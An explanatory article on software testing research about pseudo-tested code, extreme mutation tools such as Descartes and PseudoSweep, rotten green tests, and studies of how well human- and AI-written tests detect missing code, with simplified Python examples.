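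In practice, nobody knows in advance which passing runs executed faulty code. Feyzi and Parsa train a classifier to pick out passing runs whose path through the program resembles that of failing runs, and report that this makes fault localization more accurate.

Lucky tests can also cause a developer to throw away the only test that finds a fault. Some tools shrink a test suite by dropping tests that add no coverage. In the example with the middle number, two sets of four tests each cover the same statements as the full set of six. One of them has the lucky test in place of the failing test, so every test in it passes.

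### Where to put assertions

If errors often disappear before they reach the output, it makes sense to check the program's state earlier. An assertion can be placed inside a method, just before the method returns, in the test that calls it, or at the end of the whole program. Each later position gives an error more chances to disappear before it is checked.

In `scale` with the input 8, an assertion just before the return statement could still catch the wrong y. Sometimes an assertion there is too late. Jahangirova and colleagues give an example in which x should become x + 2 but becomes 3x, and the next step replaces x with its remainder on division by 4. For an input of 5, x is 15 instead of 7 after the first step, but both leave a remainder of 3, so only an assertion between the two steps would catch the error.

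In 1994, Voas and Miller proposed simulating faults and errors in a program to find where tests would probably miss them, and putting assertions there. The results for Java suggest that this could lead developers to put assertions in the wrong places. In single methods, mutants produced vanishing errors but real faults did not, so Jahangirova and colleagues advise against using mutants to decide where assertions go. They recommend that developers who write unit tests strengthen their checks of what a method returns and changes, because assertions about its inner steps would catch little more.

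This advice assumes that the outer checks can detect any deviation. They could in the experiment, because the researchers had the fixed program to compare with. A developer writing a test has no such reference and usually checks only a few values. The tool could also record private fields when it compared objects, so an ordinary test may be unable to detect some of the errors that the tool counted as visible, like the wrong total in the `Calculation` class.

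For system tests, Jahangirova and colleagues instead suggest checking intermediate results as well as the final output, or testing parts of the system separately before combining them. In a compiler, for example, a developer could check the program being compiled after each stage of translation. They add that this may be hard, because system tests usually treat the system as a black box, without access to its intermediate results.

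## How is code found that tests run but do not need?

A tool can check whether tests need a piece of code by deleting the code and running the tests again. If the tests had executed that code and they all still pass without it, the code is pseudo-tested. Researchers call deleting the whole body of a method *extreme mutation*.

### Emptying one method at a time

Niedermayr and colleagues used extreme mutation on Java programs in four steps, and later tools largely follow them:

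1. Add logging statements to the program so that it records every method it enters.
2. Run all the tests once and note which tests execute which methods. Discard any test that already fails.
3. Choose a method that at least one test executes, and delete its body. If the method has to return a value, replace the body with a single statement that returns a fixed value.
4. Run the tests that execute this method and note which of them fail. Then restore the method and return to step 3 with the next one.

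A mutant may run forever, for example if the deleted code would have ended a loop. Niedermayr and colleagues therefore stopped any test that took more than twice as long as the slowest test on the original program.

The tool skips some methods because their results would mean little. Emptying a method that is already empty changes nothing, and Niedermayr and colleagues considered one-statement methods that only read or set a field too trivial to test. They also skipped constructors, which set up new objects, and methods that the compiler generates. Vera-Pérez and colleagues excluded further methods, including those that always return the same constant and `hashCode`, a standard Java method that turns an object into a whole number. A version of `hashCode` that always returns 0 still obeys its main rule, that equal objects must get the same number.

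The replacement value depends on what the method returns:

| The method returns | Fixed values |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None, the body is just deleted |
| True or false | false, true |
| A whole number | 0, 1 |
| Text | an empty string, "A" |
| An object | null (no object) |
| An array | an empty array |

Where the table gives two values, the tool creates two mutants, because a single value might happen to be the one the test expects. Vera-Pérez and colleagues added the last two rows. Niedermayr and colleagues left methods that return objects out of their main results because they had to write special code to construct suitable objects. The methods they could analyse without such code made up about 50% to 65% of all methods in their projects.

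### How a method gets its label

In the `Calculation` class, `add` has only one extreme mutant, which survives. `is_even` has two, and the test kills only the one that always returns "false".

Researchers label `is_even` differently. Niedermayr and colleagues and Vera-Pérez and colleagues both classify it as required if the tests kill at least one of its mutants. Betka and Wagner (2021), in *Extreme mutation testing in practice*, call a method *partially tested* if only one of its two mutants survives. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024), in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, also define this third category, but they count partially tested methods as pseudo-tested because a developer may want to improve the tests for either kind of method. The same test results can therefore make `is_even` required in one study and pseudo-tested in another, so counts from studies with different rules are not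 directly comparable.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues define the labels by a method's effects, which are the value it returns and any changes it makes to its own object or to others. Their definition therefore doesn't depend on particular return values. They call a pseudo-tested method defined this way an idealised concept, which extreme mutation approximates by removing all the effects at once.

### Deleting single statements

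A required method can still contain statements that the tests don't need. *PSEUDOSWEEP* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2024) describes a tool that deletes individual statements as well as whole method bodies. The tool found 722 pseudo-tested statements in 27 Java projects. Extreme mutation alone would have missed 350 of them, because they were inside required methods. *PyPseudo* (Bekele, 2025) combines the two kinds of deletion in a tool for Python.

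PseudoSweep doesn't make a separate copy of the program for each deletion. It creates one instrumented program, called a *metamutant*, in which every statement has a switch. In Python, the metamutant of the correct `scale` function, which adds 2 to x, divides by 10 and rounds down, would look roughly like this:

```python
def scale(x):
    y = 0                      # default value
    if switch_on(1):
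        y = x + 2
    if switch_on(2):
        return y // 10
    return 0 if first_default() else 1
```

With both switches on, this function behaves like the original. Turning off switch 1 deletes the calculation but leaves y with a default value, because the Java version would not compile without one. Turning off switch 2 makes the function return 0 on one run and 1 on another.

Suppose a test asserts that `scale(15)` is 1. With switch 1 off, the function returns 0 and the test fails, so the calculation is required. With switch 2 off, the test fails if the default return value is 0 but passes if it is 1, so the return statement is partially tested. If the test asserts only that the result is below 3, it passes in all three cases, so both statements are pseudo-tested.

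A developer needs to compile the metamutant only once, and each switch corresponds to a statement in the source code. PIT, a widely used mutation testing tool for Java, instead changes the compiled program, where it is hard to tell which instructions belong to which source statement.

Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same program, can distort the results. PseudoSweep runs each test three times on the unchanged program and discards any test that fails. It then turns off one statement at a time and runs the test up to three more times, stopping as soon as the test fails, throws an exception or takes too long. One lucky pass is therefore not enough for a statement to be called pseudo-tested. But a flaky test that passes the initial runs and fails later can still make a removable statement look required.

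### A required method with a removable statement

Maton and colleagues give an example from Apache Commons Codec, a Java library for encoding and decoding data. The `decode` method of its `PercentCodec` class decodes percent-encoded data, a format in which a space becomes "%20". If the input is invalid, the method should throw a particular exception. In Python, the test for this case comes to:

```python
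def test_invalid_input():
    try:
        codec.decode(invalid_input)
    except Exception as e:
        assert isinstance(e, DecoderError)
```

If someone deletes the statement that throws the exception, `decode` returns normally. The `except` block then never runs, so the test passes without evaluating its only assertion. Yet `decode` is a required method, because at least one test fails if its whole body is missing. A developer can repair the test by adding a line just after the call to `decode` that makes the test fail if `decode` returns normally.

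With its default settings, PIT would probably not have revealed this problem, because it rarely changes statements that throw exceptions. In the 27 projects, it created only 82 mutants for 1,997 such statements. PseudoSweep found 16 removable ones inside required methods, and PIT had created no mutants for any of them.

### How much time it saves

For extreme mutation, Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry (2018), in *Descartes*, built an add-on to PIT. Their tool, Descartes, replaces PIT's default engine, Gregor, which makes small changes such as reversing a condition or adding 1 to a result. They ran both engines on 21 Java projects. These four show how much the savings varied:

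| Project | Extreme mutants | Ordinary mutants | Extreme time | Ordinary time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | 4,713 | 43,916 | 2 h 25 min | 56 h 48 min |
| Java Git | 7,152 | 78,316 | 1 h 30 min | 16 h 2 min |
| Jaxen | 1,252 | 12,210 | 1 min 31 s | 24 min 40 s |
| Urban Airship client | 3,082 | 17,345 | 7 min 25 s | 11 min 31 s |

Across all 21 projects, extreme mutation took about 8.6 hours in total and ordinary mutation took about 108 hours. More than half of the 108 hours came from Spoon, a library for analysing Java code. Ordinary mutation took about 24 times as long as extreme mutation on Spoon but only about 1.6 times as long on the Urban Airship client. The number of mutants explains only part of this difference, because some tests also take much longer to run than others.

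Betka and Wagner compared the methods on a commercial Java project from the semiconductor testing industry. Its 11,424 unit tests normally finish in 12 seconds. Extreme mutation created 2,706 mutants and took 13 minutes, while PIT's default set created 7,989 and took 37 minutes. Using all 66 of PIT's kinds of change created 79,350 mutants and took 4 hours and 1 minute.

Extreme mutation also gives developers less to review. In the same project, 2,176 of the default mutants survived, while extreme mutation found 291 pseudo-tested methods. At five minutes each, a figure Betka and Wagner chose only for illustration, reviewing the methods would take about 24 hours and reviewing the default mutants about 181. But the two developers they interviewed said they would be most likely to fix such problems while writing the tests, and even 13 minutes is too long to wait at that stage. Betka and Wagner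 suggest that analysing only part of the test suite at a time might make extreme mutation fast enough.

Deleting statements creates more mutants than deleting method bodies, but still far fewer than ordinary mutation. Maton and colleagues cite a study by Deng, Offutt and Li in which statement deletion needed 81% fewer mutants than a full set. Test suites that killed every statement-deletion mutant also killed 92% of the full set on average. In *Where Tests Fall Short*, Maton and colleagues ran PseudoSweep on 30 Java classes, each with only its own test class. It took a median of 19.9 seconds per class, which is fast enough for a developer to use while working on a single class.

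Extreme mutation is less useful as a quick estimate of the ordinary mutation score. Across the 21 projects, the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.6. In SCIFIO, a library for scientific image files, the tests killed 94% of the extreme mutants but only 48% of the ordinary ones, probably because longer methods count for more in the ordinary score. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found 62 pseudo-tested methods in SCIFIO that handle image metadata. Descartes creates only one or two mutants for such a method, but PIT created 7,598 ordinary mutants across the 62 methods, and the tests killed none of them.

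### When the labels mislead

Equivalent mutants are rarer in extreme mutation than in ordinary mutation, because removing a whole method body usually changes the program's behavior. Niedermayr and colleagues checked a random sample by hand and judged the number of equivalent mutants left after their filters to be negligible.

Maton and colleagues examined 119 statements that PseudoSweep reported as pseudo-tested inside required methods. Deleting four of them produced equivalent mutants, because the default value was the same as the original. PseudoSweep misclassified another 11 because it couldn't handle certain test annotations or multithreaded programs. So about one in eight reports did not point to a real gap in the tests. A further 12 statements did jobs, such as logging, that developers rarely want to test.

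The choice of fixed values also affects the results. If a test expects a method to return 1, it will still pass when the tool replaces the method body with "return 1". Trying more values can only reduce the number of pseudo-tested methods if one killed mutant is enough to make a method required, but can only increase it if partially tested methods count as pseudo-tested. In the second case, one surviving mutant is enough to make a method pseudo-tested.

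For many methods that return objects, null is the only replacement value. If a test tries to use the missing object, the program crashes and the test fails. The method then counts as required, even if no test checks anything about the object it normally returns.

A required method may have many effects that no test checks. Maton and colleagues describe an extreme case in Commons Codec, where a method uses a long series of text replacements to turn a word into a code for its pronunciation. The method is required, and twelve tests execute all 63 of its statements, but PseudoSweep could remove any one of 23 statements without making a test fail. One of these statements handles words that begin with "trough", and adding one assertion that checks the code for "trough" makes it required. With its default mutation operators, PIT created only three mutants in the whole method, and the tests killed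 two.

The opposite also happens, where tests kill ordinary mutants in a method but still pass when its whole body is removed. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found an example in jsoup, a Java library for HTML. PIT created 69 mutants in one pseudo-tested method, and the tests killed them all because each one crashed the program, giving the method a mutation score of 100%. Across their 21 projects, 63 pseudo-tested methods had a perfect mutation score, although 34 of these had only one or two mutants, which were easy to kill.

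Another example is a method in AuthzForce, a library that decides who may access what. The method throws an exception if it receives fewer than two arguments. Six tests execute it, but always with more than two arguments, so it never throws the exception and the tests pass without it. PIT created five mutants of the method. The tests killed two of them, but only because those mutants threw an exception when the number of arguments was valid. Stricter assertions on the existing inputs would not detect the method's removal, so the developer needs to add a test that passes too few arguments and expects the exception.

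## How common is pseudo-tested code, and is it worth fixing?

In the Java projects researchers have examined, roughly one in ten methods that tests execute is pseudo-tested. The rate varies greatly between projects. The lead developers of three projects reviewed pseudo-tested methods in their own code and judged about 30% of them worth more testing.

### How many methods are pseudo-tested

Four studies counted pseudo-tested methods as follows. The rates are shares of the methods that tests execute, after each study's exclusions.

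| Study | Projects | Pseudo-tested methods | Rate | Range across projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niedermayr and colleagues | 14 open-source | 1,255 | 11.4% for unit tests, 35.5% for system tests | 1.9% to 71.4% |
| Vera-Pérez and colleagues | 21 open-source | 2,540 of 28,808 | 9% | 1% to 46% |
| Betka and Wagner | 1 commercial | 291 of 2,041 | 14% | – |
| Maton and colleagues | 27 open-source | 578 of 7,163 | 8.1% | 0% to 100% |

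The first row gives averages of the projects' rates. The other rows pool all the methods, so large projects count for more in them. In the study by Vera-Pérez and colleagues, the median project had a rate of only about 4%, but two large projects, JFreeChart and PDFBox, accounted for 949 of the 2,540 pseudo-tested methods.

Maton and colleagues report lower figures in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, where 6.1% of methods and 1.08% of statements were pseudo-tested. These are percentages of all code, including code that no test runs. Among executed code, the figures are 8.1% of methods and 1.4% of statements.

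Commons Math alone contains 5,633 of the 7,163 executed methods, so it largely determines the 8.1% figure. Maton and colleagues chose four well-known Apache Commons libraries and picked the other 23 projects at random from Maven Central, the largest official repository of Java software. In the Apache libraries, 6.6% of executed methods were pseudo-tested, compared with 22% (151 of 694) in the random projects. The libraries that researchers usually study may therefore have better tests than most Java code, although 694 methods is a small sample.

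The earlier studies found pseudo-tested methods in every project, but Maton and colleagues found none in seven of theirs. Tests execute only 64 methods in those seven projects combined, and just two in the project with a rate of 100%.

### Unit tests and system tests

Niedermayr and colleagues studied six projects with unit tests and eight with system tests. The rate of pseudo-tested code in the unit-test projects ranged from 1.9% in Commons Lang to 18.9% in ConQAT Engine Core. It varied more in the system-test projects, from 6.4% in DaisyDiff to 71.4% in LittleProxy.

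The researchers had expected higher rates of pseudo-tested code for system tests, because each of these tests executes many methods. They conclude that method coverage is a usable guide to the effectiveness of unit tests but not of system tests. In the Predictor project, for example, system tests execute 72% of the methods, but they estimate that only 34% of all methods are both executed and required.

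However, no project appears in both groups, so part of the difference may come from the projects themselves. For the second group, the researchers ran only the system tests, even if a project also had unit tests that might have checked some of the methods the system tests did not. The highest rate, in LittleProxy, is based on only about 49 methods, 35 of which were pseudo-tested. The 35.5% average is therefore not a good estimate of how many methods go unchecked when a large system runs its full test suite.

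### Why some projects have so many

Projects with low coverage tend to have a higher share of pseudo-tested methods among those their tests execute. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between method coverage and the pseudo-tested rate. Excluding SCIFIO, the project with the highest rate, strengthens the correlation to about −0.73.

They doubt that coverage directly affects the rate, and think well-tested projects tend to have both high coverage and good checks. AuthzForce and XWiki Rendering have almost the same method coverage, 47% and 45%, but 4% of AuthzForce's analysed methods are pseudo-tested, compared with 12% of XWiki Rendering's. AuthzForce relies almost entirely on parameterised tests, which repeat the same test with many different inputs.

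In SCIFIO, 72 of the 158 analysed methods (46%) are pseudo-tested. Of these, 62 belong to a single class that inserts metadata into DICOM images, a medical imaging format. An image doesn't always need all of this metadata, and the tests don't check whether it is present. Without those 62 methods, the rate would be about 10%.

PDFBox, a library for creating and editing PDF files, has a rate of 21% for a different reason. A person has to look at some of its output to judge whether it is correct, so precise automatic checks are hard to write.

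At the other extreme, Commons CLI and JOpt Simple have only two pseudo-tested methods each. Both are small libraries whose tests cover at least 97% of their lines. Three of the four methods create an exception message, and the fourth returns a text description of an object.

### The same library in different studies

Five Apache Commons libraries appear in two of the studies, which makes it possible to see how much the rates depend on the method of counting:

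| Library | Niedermayr and colleagues (2016) | Vera-Pérez and colleagues (2018) | Maton and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang | 1.9% | 2.5% | – |
| Collections | 9.5% | 3.2% | – |
| Math | 10.6% | – | 6.9% |
| Codec | – | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| CLI | – | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Vera-Pérez and colleagues excluded deprecated methods, which developers have marked as obsolete, and added methods that return objects or arrays. They suggest these changes explain why their rates are generally lower than those of Niedermayr and colleagues. Maton and colleagues also count partially tested methods, which probably helps explain why their rates for Codec and CLI are twice as high. But the studies took place years apart, so changes to the libraries and their tests may also have affected the results. A difference of a few percentage points between studies is therefore weak evidence of whose tests are better.

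### Gaps inside required methods

Counts of pseudo-tested methods leave out pseudo-tested statements inside required methods. Maton and colleagues found 350 such statements across 27 projects in 2024. Commons Codec and Commons Math together had 244 of them, and 14 projects had none.

In *Where Tests Fall Short*, Maton and colleagues found a higher rate of about 5%, or 67 of 1,480 executed statements in 30 Java classes. However, 40 of the 67 were in one class of text utilities, and 19 classes had none. The researchers also ran only each class's own tests, so tests elsewhere in the project might have checked some of these statements.

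For the 2024 study, they examined 92 pseudo-tested statements by hand to find out why the tests didn't need them:

- For 70 statements, a test executed the statement but had no assertion aimed at it.
- For nine, the suite had no test designed for that statement. Six of these were "if" statements whose condition was never true in any test.
- For seven, an assertion checked only part of the output.
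- For six, a test expected an exception and passed even if the exception came from the wrong place.

These proportions may not hold for other code. The statements came from only 30 methods, which the researchers did not choose at random, and the pronunciation encoder in Commons Codec alone has 23 such statements.

Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, looked at the outcomes of decisions instead of statements. Their tool forces a decision to go the opposite way. In 11 Java projects, they could reverse 18.2% of the 32,944 covered outcomes without making any test fail. The share ranged from 5.4% in Commons CSV to 25.0% in JFreeChart. Even among methods with every outcome covered, a third had at least one they could reverse without a test failing.

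This is a stricter standard than extreme mutation because the rest of the method stays in place. In Commons CLI, the tests did not detect the reversal of 8.3% of covered outcomes, although Vera-Pérez and colleagues had found that only 1.4% of the methods they analysed there were pseudo-tested.

Rahman and colleagues also examined 22 of the unnoticed reversals, two from each project. In 11 cases, the program gave the same result for the tests' inputs, so a developer would need a different input to detect the change. In eight cases, the reversal changed something internal but not the result that mattered. One of these only removed a shortcut in a comparison. Only two reversals caused a visible difference that no assertion checked, and the last case was a measurement artefact.

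The 70 of 92 statements that lacked an assertion do not necessarily contradict this, because Maton and colleagues did not separate missing assertions from missing inputs in that group. In the pronunciation encoder, for example, the assertion that makes the "trough" statement required also supplies a new input, the word "trough". So the 70 cases do not show that stricter checks on the existing inputs would be enough.

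### Do tests miss more faults in this code?

Vera-Pérez and colleagues put ordinary mutants into pseudo-tested and required methods. In all 21 projects, the mutation score was lower in the pseudo-tested methods, by an average of 52 percentage points. The difference was smallest in PDFBox, where the tests killed 32% of the mutants in pseudo-tested methods and 68% in required ones. Maton and colleagues found overall scores of 40% for pseudo-tested methods and 82% for required ones.

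You would expect a difference like this, because tests that still pass when a whole method is missing will rarely fail after a small change to it. Rahman and colleagues' results are less circular, because they introduced separate faults into code controlled by the outcomes they had tested. Tests were 12.4 to 54.7 percentage points more likely to miss a fault if the outcome could be reversed without any test failing.

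These results concern faults that researchers introduced. None of the four studies in the first table checked whether pseudo-tested methods contain more real bugs than other methods. The results show where tests offer little protection, but a developer still has to decide whether the code is important enough to protect.

### How serious are the gaps?

Niedermayr and colleagues sorted all their pseudo-tested methods by purpose and gave each purpose a severity:

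| Severity | Purpose of the method |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | `hashCode`, random behaviour, helpers for tests |
| Low | Logging, closing files or connections, caching, validating arguments |
| Medium | Notifying other parts of the program, preparing a computation, reading or setting properties, converting values |
| High | Comparing objects, the main program logic |

In 11 of the 14 projects, more than half of the pseudo-tested methods were of medium or high severity. However, the researchers had too many methods to inspect all the code, so they judged each method's purpose from its name. They also set the severities themselves, without asking the projects' developers.

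In video calls, Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects and asked whether each one was worth the time to write or improve a test. They discussed all 13 pseudo-tested methods in AuthzForce and a random quarter of those in the other two projects.

| Project | Methods discussed | Worth more testing |
|---|---|---|
| AuthzForce | 13 | 6 (46%) |
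| Sat4j | 35 | 8 (23%) |
| Spoon | 53 | 16 (30%) |
| Total | 101 | 30 (30%) |

(The paper prints 23% for Spoon, but 16 of 53 is 30%.)

If the random samples are representative, Sat4j has about 33 methods worth more testing and Spoon about 64. Once a tool has produced the list, finding them takes about two minutes per method, based on the three calls, which lasted 3 hours and 21 minutes in total.

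### Why developers fix or ignore them

In all three projects, developers wanted better tests for methods that support a core function or that much of the code uses. The Sat4j developers also named methods that outside programs depend on. For Spoon, unfinished new features needed a clear specification. The AuthzForce developers considered whether a method was the only way to reach certain features of a class, or whether it checked that an operation's inputs were valid.

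Developers in all three projects rejected methods that belong to rarely used features. The Spoon and Sat4j developers also rejected methods that seemed too simple to need a test. The AuthzForce developers saw no need to test code that formats log messages or creates exceptions. In Spoon, the rejected methods included automatically generated code, features that were moving to another interface, and methods that only pass a call on to another method. Others existed only because Java requires a class to define every method of an interface it implements.

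Some of these judgements contradict the severity table. Niedermayr and colleagues rated validation as low severity, but the AuthzForce developers wanted precise tests for even very simple methods that validate inputs. Optimisation also has a low rating, but Sat4j's lead developer wrote a new test after learning that the existing ones did not check the effect of an important optimisation. A method's general purpose is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs a test.

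Vera-Pérez and colleagues found that some methods met criteria both for and against fixing, and the developers decided these cases from their knowledge of the code. The researchers think this choice would be difficult to automate and that it is unreasonable to require projects to have no pseudo-tested methods.

Betka and Wagner found a similar mix in their commercial project when they examined 25 of its 291 pseudo-tested methods. Eight were pseudo-tested because their tests had no assertions, and three because a good test missed something, such as a table header. The other 14 had side effects that the tests were never meant to check, such as writing to a log. Betka and Wagner would improve the tests for the first 11 and only mark the other 14 in coverage reports. They chose the 25 methods for variety, so the split is not an estimate for the whole project.

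The two developers interviewed both thought that fixing pseudo-tested methods was relevant for checking that code works and for catching later breakage. They said they would have written more or better tests if coverage reports had highlighted these methods, except for methods outside the package their tests targeted. Counting pseudo-tested lines as uncovered would lower the project's line coverage from 89% to 82%.

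Developers with other work to do may not act on what they say in an interview. Vera-Pérez and colleagues also reported eight hand-picked testing problems to seven projects. They submitted fixes for four of them, all of which the developers accepted, and only described the other four. Of those, the Sat4j developer fixed the two in his project, the Spoon team recorded theirs for later, and the team behind Flink, a data-processing system, took no action. Developers generally agreed that the problems were relevant but prioritized new features and known bugs.

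Some fixes also take more than an extra assertion. According to *Testing beyond coverage*, an article in Increment magazine, a test often cannot call a private method directly and has to reach it through public methods, which is not always easy. In Betka and Wagner's project, the tests for a class that managed network connections never checked that the connections worked. To fix this, the researchers had to add methods to the class so that tests could check how many sessions were open.

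### Other languages and tests written by AI

Java projects still provide almost all the evidence on how common pseudo-tested code is, including all the rates above, even those from 2025 and 2026. Vera-Pérez and colleagues warn that their rates may not apply to other languages. Bekele's Python tool does not by itself show how common such code is in Python.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compares tests written by Claude, a language model from Anthropic, with human-written tests from Django and Pandas, two widely used Python projects. For each test, the researchers put ordinary mutants into the code it executes, excluding code that only helps set up the test. The share of mutants killed was similar in all three sets of tests. With 95% confidence, the AI-written tests were at most 5.9% worse than Django's and at most 2% worse than those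 of Pandas. But ordinary mutation scores do not show how many methods could be removed without a test failing, so it is still unknown how much pseudo-tested code AI-written tests leave.

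## What do tests that check nothing look like in practice?

A test that checks nothing often looks normal. It sets up data, calls the code and passes, and it may even contain an assertion. Of the eight testing problems that Vera-Pérez and colleagues reported to developers, two came from a missing assertion, two from an assertion in the wrong place, three from an assertion that was too weak, and one from a missing input. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

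### Four tests that pass when the code is missing

The following four tests come from widely used Java libraries. The snippets are simplified and translated into Python.

Commons Codec has a method that reports whether two words have the same code. Its only test called the method on a list of word pairs but had no assertion:

```python
def test_is_encode_equal():
    pairs = [("Meyer", "Müller"), ("Meyer", "Mayr"), ("Miyagi", "Miyako")]
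    for a, b in pairs:
        result = encoder.is_encode_equal(b, a)
```

The method should return "true" for every pair. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues added an assertion for this, they found that the first pair was wrong and replaced it. Without an assertion, the wrong pair could not make the test fail.

In Commons Collections, some iterators do not support adding or removing items, so their `add` and `remove` methods should throw an exception. The test for one of them catches the exception and ignores it:

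```python
def test_add():
    it = make_iterator()
    try:
        it.add(value)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

This test has the same gap as the one for invalid input in Commons Codec, so it still passes if someone empties `add`. Two `add` methods and four `remove` methods in the library were pseudo-tested. The researchers repaired the test in the same way, by inserting a call to `fail()` just after `it.add(value)`. (In Python, the call would have to go in an `else` branch, because `except Exception` also catches failed assertions.) The repaired test still accepts any exception, so it would pass if `add` crashed for an unrelated reason.

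A test in the software development kit for Amazon Web Services has a precise assertion, but places it inside a method that the program is supposed to call:

```python
def test_typical():
    class FakeSocket(Socket):
        def set_enabled_protocols(self, protocols):
            assert protocols == expected
    factory.prepare_socket(FakeSocket())
```

The real `prepare_socket` passes a list of protocols to the socket, which triggers the assertion. An empty `prepare_socket` never calls the socket, so the assertion doesn't run and the test passes. Four tests followed this pattern. In the repaired version, the fake socket only records the protocols, and the test compares them with the expected list after `prepare_socket` returns.

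Commons IO has a class that writes the same data to two outputs. Its test compares the outputs with each other:

```python
def test_tee():
    out1, out2 = BytesIO(), BytesIO()
    tee = TeeOutputStream(out1, out2)
    tee.write(data)
    assert out1.getvalue() == out2.getvalue()
```

If `write` does nothing, both outputs are empty, so they are equal. The repaired test compares each output with a third one that it fills directly. Tests that check a relation between two results often have this weakness. For example, a test that checks that the exponential function's results for *a* and −*a* multiply to 1 would also pass if the function always returned 1.

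The repairs raised coverage by only 0.2% in Commons Codec and 0.07% in Commons IO, although both test suites could now detect faults they had missed.

Developers don't always agree that such a test is deficient. In Flink, a method loads a configuration but must leave one field unchanged. The test asserts only that the field keeps its value, so it would also pass if the method did nothing. Flink's developers said they had designed the test specifically to check that the field doesn't change, while Vera-Pérez and colleagues thought it should also check that the configuration had loaded.

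### Rotten green tests

Some tests contain assertions that never run, even when the program is complete. Because testing tools often show passing tests in green, researchers call these *rotten green tests*. Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2018), in *Rotten Green Tests*, give an example from Pharo, an open-source programming language. In Python, it would look roughly like this:

```python
def test_print_with_delimiter():
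    result = ""
    stream = io.StringIO(result)
    print_items(items, stream, delimiter=", ")
    for i, word in enumerate(re.findall(r"[^, ]+", result)):
        assert word == str(items[i])
```

The programmer expected `result` to contain whatever the program wrote to the stream. But `result` remains an empty string, so the loop finds no words and never reaches the assertion. Someone reported this problem in February 2013, but the report was closed without a fix, and the test was still in Pharo at the end of 2017.

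Delplanque and colleagues built a tool called DrTest to find such tests. It reads the code to find every assertion, including those in helper methods that tests call, then runs the tests and records which assertions execute. The 2018 version counted a test as rotten only if none of its assertions ran. Across eight parts of Pharo, 34 of 14,539 tests (about 0.2%) met this definition.

A later version examined each place where a test calls an assertion. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019) used this version and found 294 rotten tests among 19,905, or about 1.5%. The rate is probably higher partly because the later version can also detect tests in which some assertions run and others don't.

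Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, looked for the same problem in 67 popular Java projects. They found 427 rotten tests in 26 of the projects and sorted them by cause:

| Category | Cause | Tests | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | The assertion is in a branch of an "if" statement that does not run | 253 | 18 |
| Fully rotten | Something else prevents it from running, such as a loop over an empty list | 110 | 16 |
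| Skip | The test returns before it reaches the assertion | 48 | 6 |
| Missed fail | The developer wrote an assertion that always fails, instead of calling `fail()` | 16 | 6 |

A Flink test, for example, contains two assertions about a data type, but they run only if the program has found information about the type. It never finds any, so neither runs.

The total of 427 overstates the number of tests that check nothing. A test counts as rotten if even one assertion does not run, although its other assertions may work well. An assertion that always fails, like the `fail()` in the repaired Commons Collections test, may be meant to run only when the program is incorrect. A test in StreamEx, a Java library, makes different assertions for Java 8 and Java 9, so any run skips one of them. The tool gives tests like this a separate label because nothing is wrong with them. The count also varies greatly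 between projects, and OptaPlanner alone has 111 of the 427.

*Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) describes an extension to Google Test, a popular C++ testing framework, that detects some rotten tests during a normal test run, so developers don't need a separate tool. The extension found 183 rotten assertions in the unit tests of the LLVM compiler project.

A search for rotten tests would have missed all four tests from the Java libraries. Two have no assertions, and the assertions in the other two run while the program is intact. The assertion in the fake socket stops running only when someone empties `prepare_socket`. To find these tests, a developer has to change the program, as extreme mutation does.

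Even a line that runs may not perform its check. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, by D. J. Leith, includes an example from Django's human-written tests. The test should confirm that a call raises an error and also issues a warning:

```python
with (
    self.assertRaisesMessage(TypeError, ...),
    self.assertWarnsMessage(RemovedInDjango71Warning, ...),
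):
    JsonResponse([1, 2, 3], safe=True)
```

Python finishes the two checks in reverse order, so when the call raises the error, the warning check ends first. Because an error is already being raised, that check exits without testing for the warning. The test would therefore still pass if someone deleted the warning. Leith notes that two separate tests would have avoided the problem.

### How common are the other kinds?

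Tests with no assertions are harder to count, because a simple search for them would also return tests that call a helper method to do the checking. Empty tests are easier to spot, and Delplanque and colleagues suggest that some are left over from unfinished work.

In Leith's study, AI agents read samples of Django and Pandas tests and looked for known bad patterns, including swallowed exceptions, assertions that are always true and writing to a log instead of asserting. They found at least one of these patterns in 7 of 342 Django tests and 2 of 344 Pandas tests. If the agents missed few cases, swallowed exceptions must be rare in these two projects. Both are mature and have careful reviews, so the rate may be higher elsewhere.

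We can also judge the importance of assertions from known bugs in test code. Leith reports that Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah found in 2015 that about two-thirds of the test bugs that let a test pass silently involved assertions. This is a share of those bugs, not of all tests, so it doesn't measure how common such tests are.

### What a test without assertions can still catch

Developers sometimes leave out assertions on purpose. A *smoke test* only checks that a feature runs without an unexpected exception. Delplanque and colleagues take no position for or against smoke tests, but explain that they are a quick, superficial way to check whether a feature is ready for further testing, and that a failure means there is a serious problem to fix right away.

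Such a test relies on the implicit oracle, which can catch a fair number of faults in some programs. Vera-Pérez and colleagues put 17 ordinary mutants into the two pseudo-tested methods in JOpt Simple, and the tests detected nine, all because the program crashed. In SCIFIO's pseudo-tested methods, tests caught only about 1% of such mutants, because wrong image metadata doesn't make a program crash.

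Delplanque and colleagues consider a rotten test worse than no test. It takes time to run, developers think it checks something, and the coverage report no longer shows that the method needs a test. A smoke test can hide the same gap, but anyone who reads the test can see that it has no assertions, while a rotten test looks like a proper check. A rotten test can still catch a crash, however, so it is worse than no test only if it keeps someone from writing a better one.

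### Tests written by AI agents

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI coding agents write tests that fail when code is missing. These agents are language models that can search a project, run commands and edit files. In each of 90 tasks, an agent receives a real open-source project and a short description of the behaviour to test.

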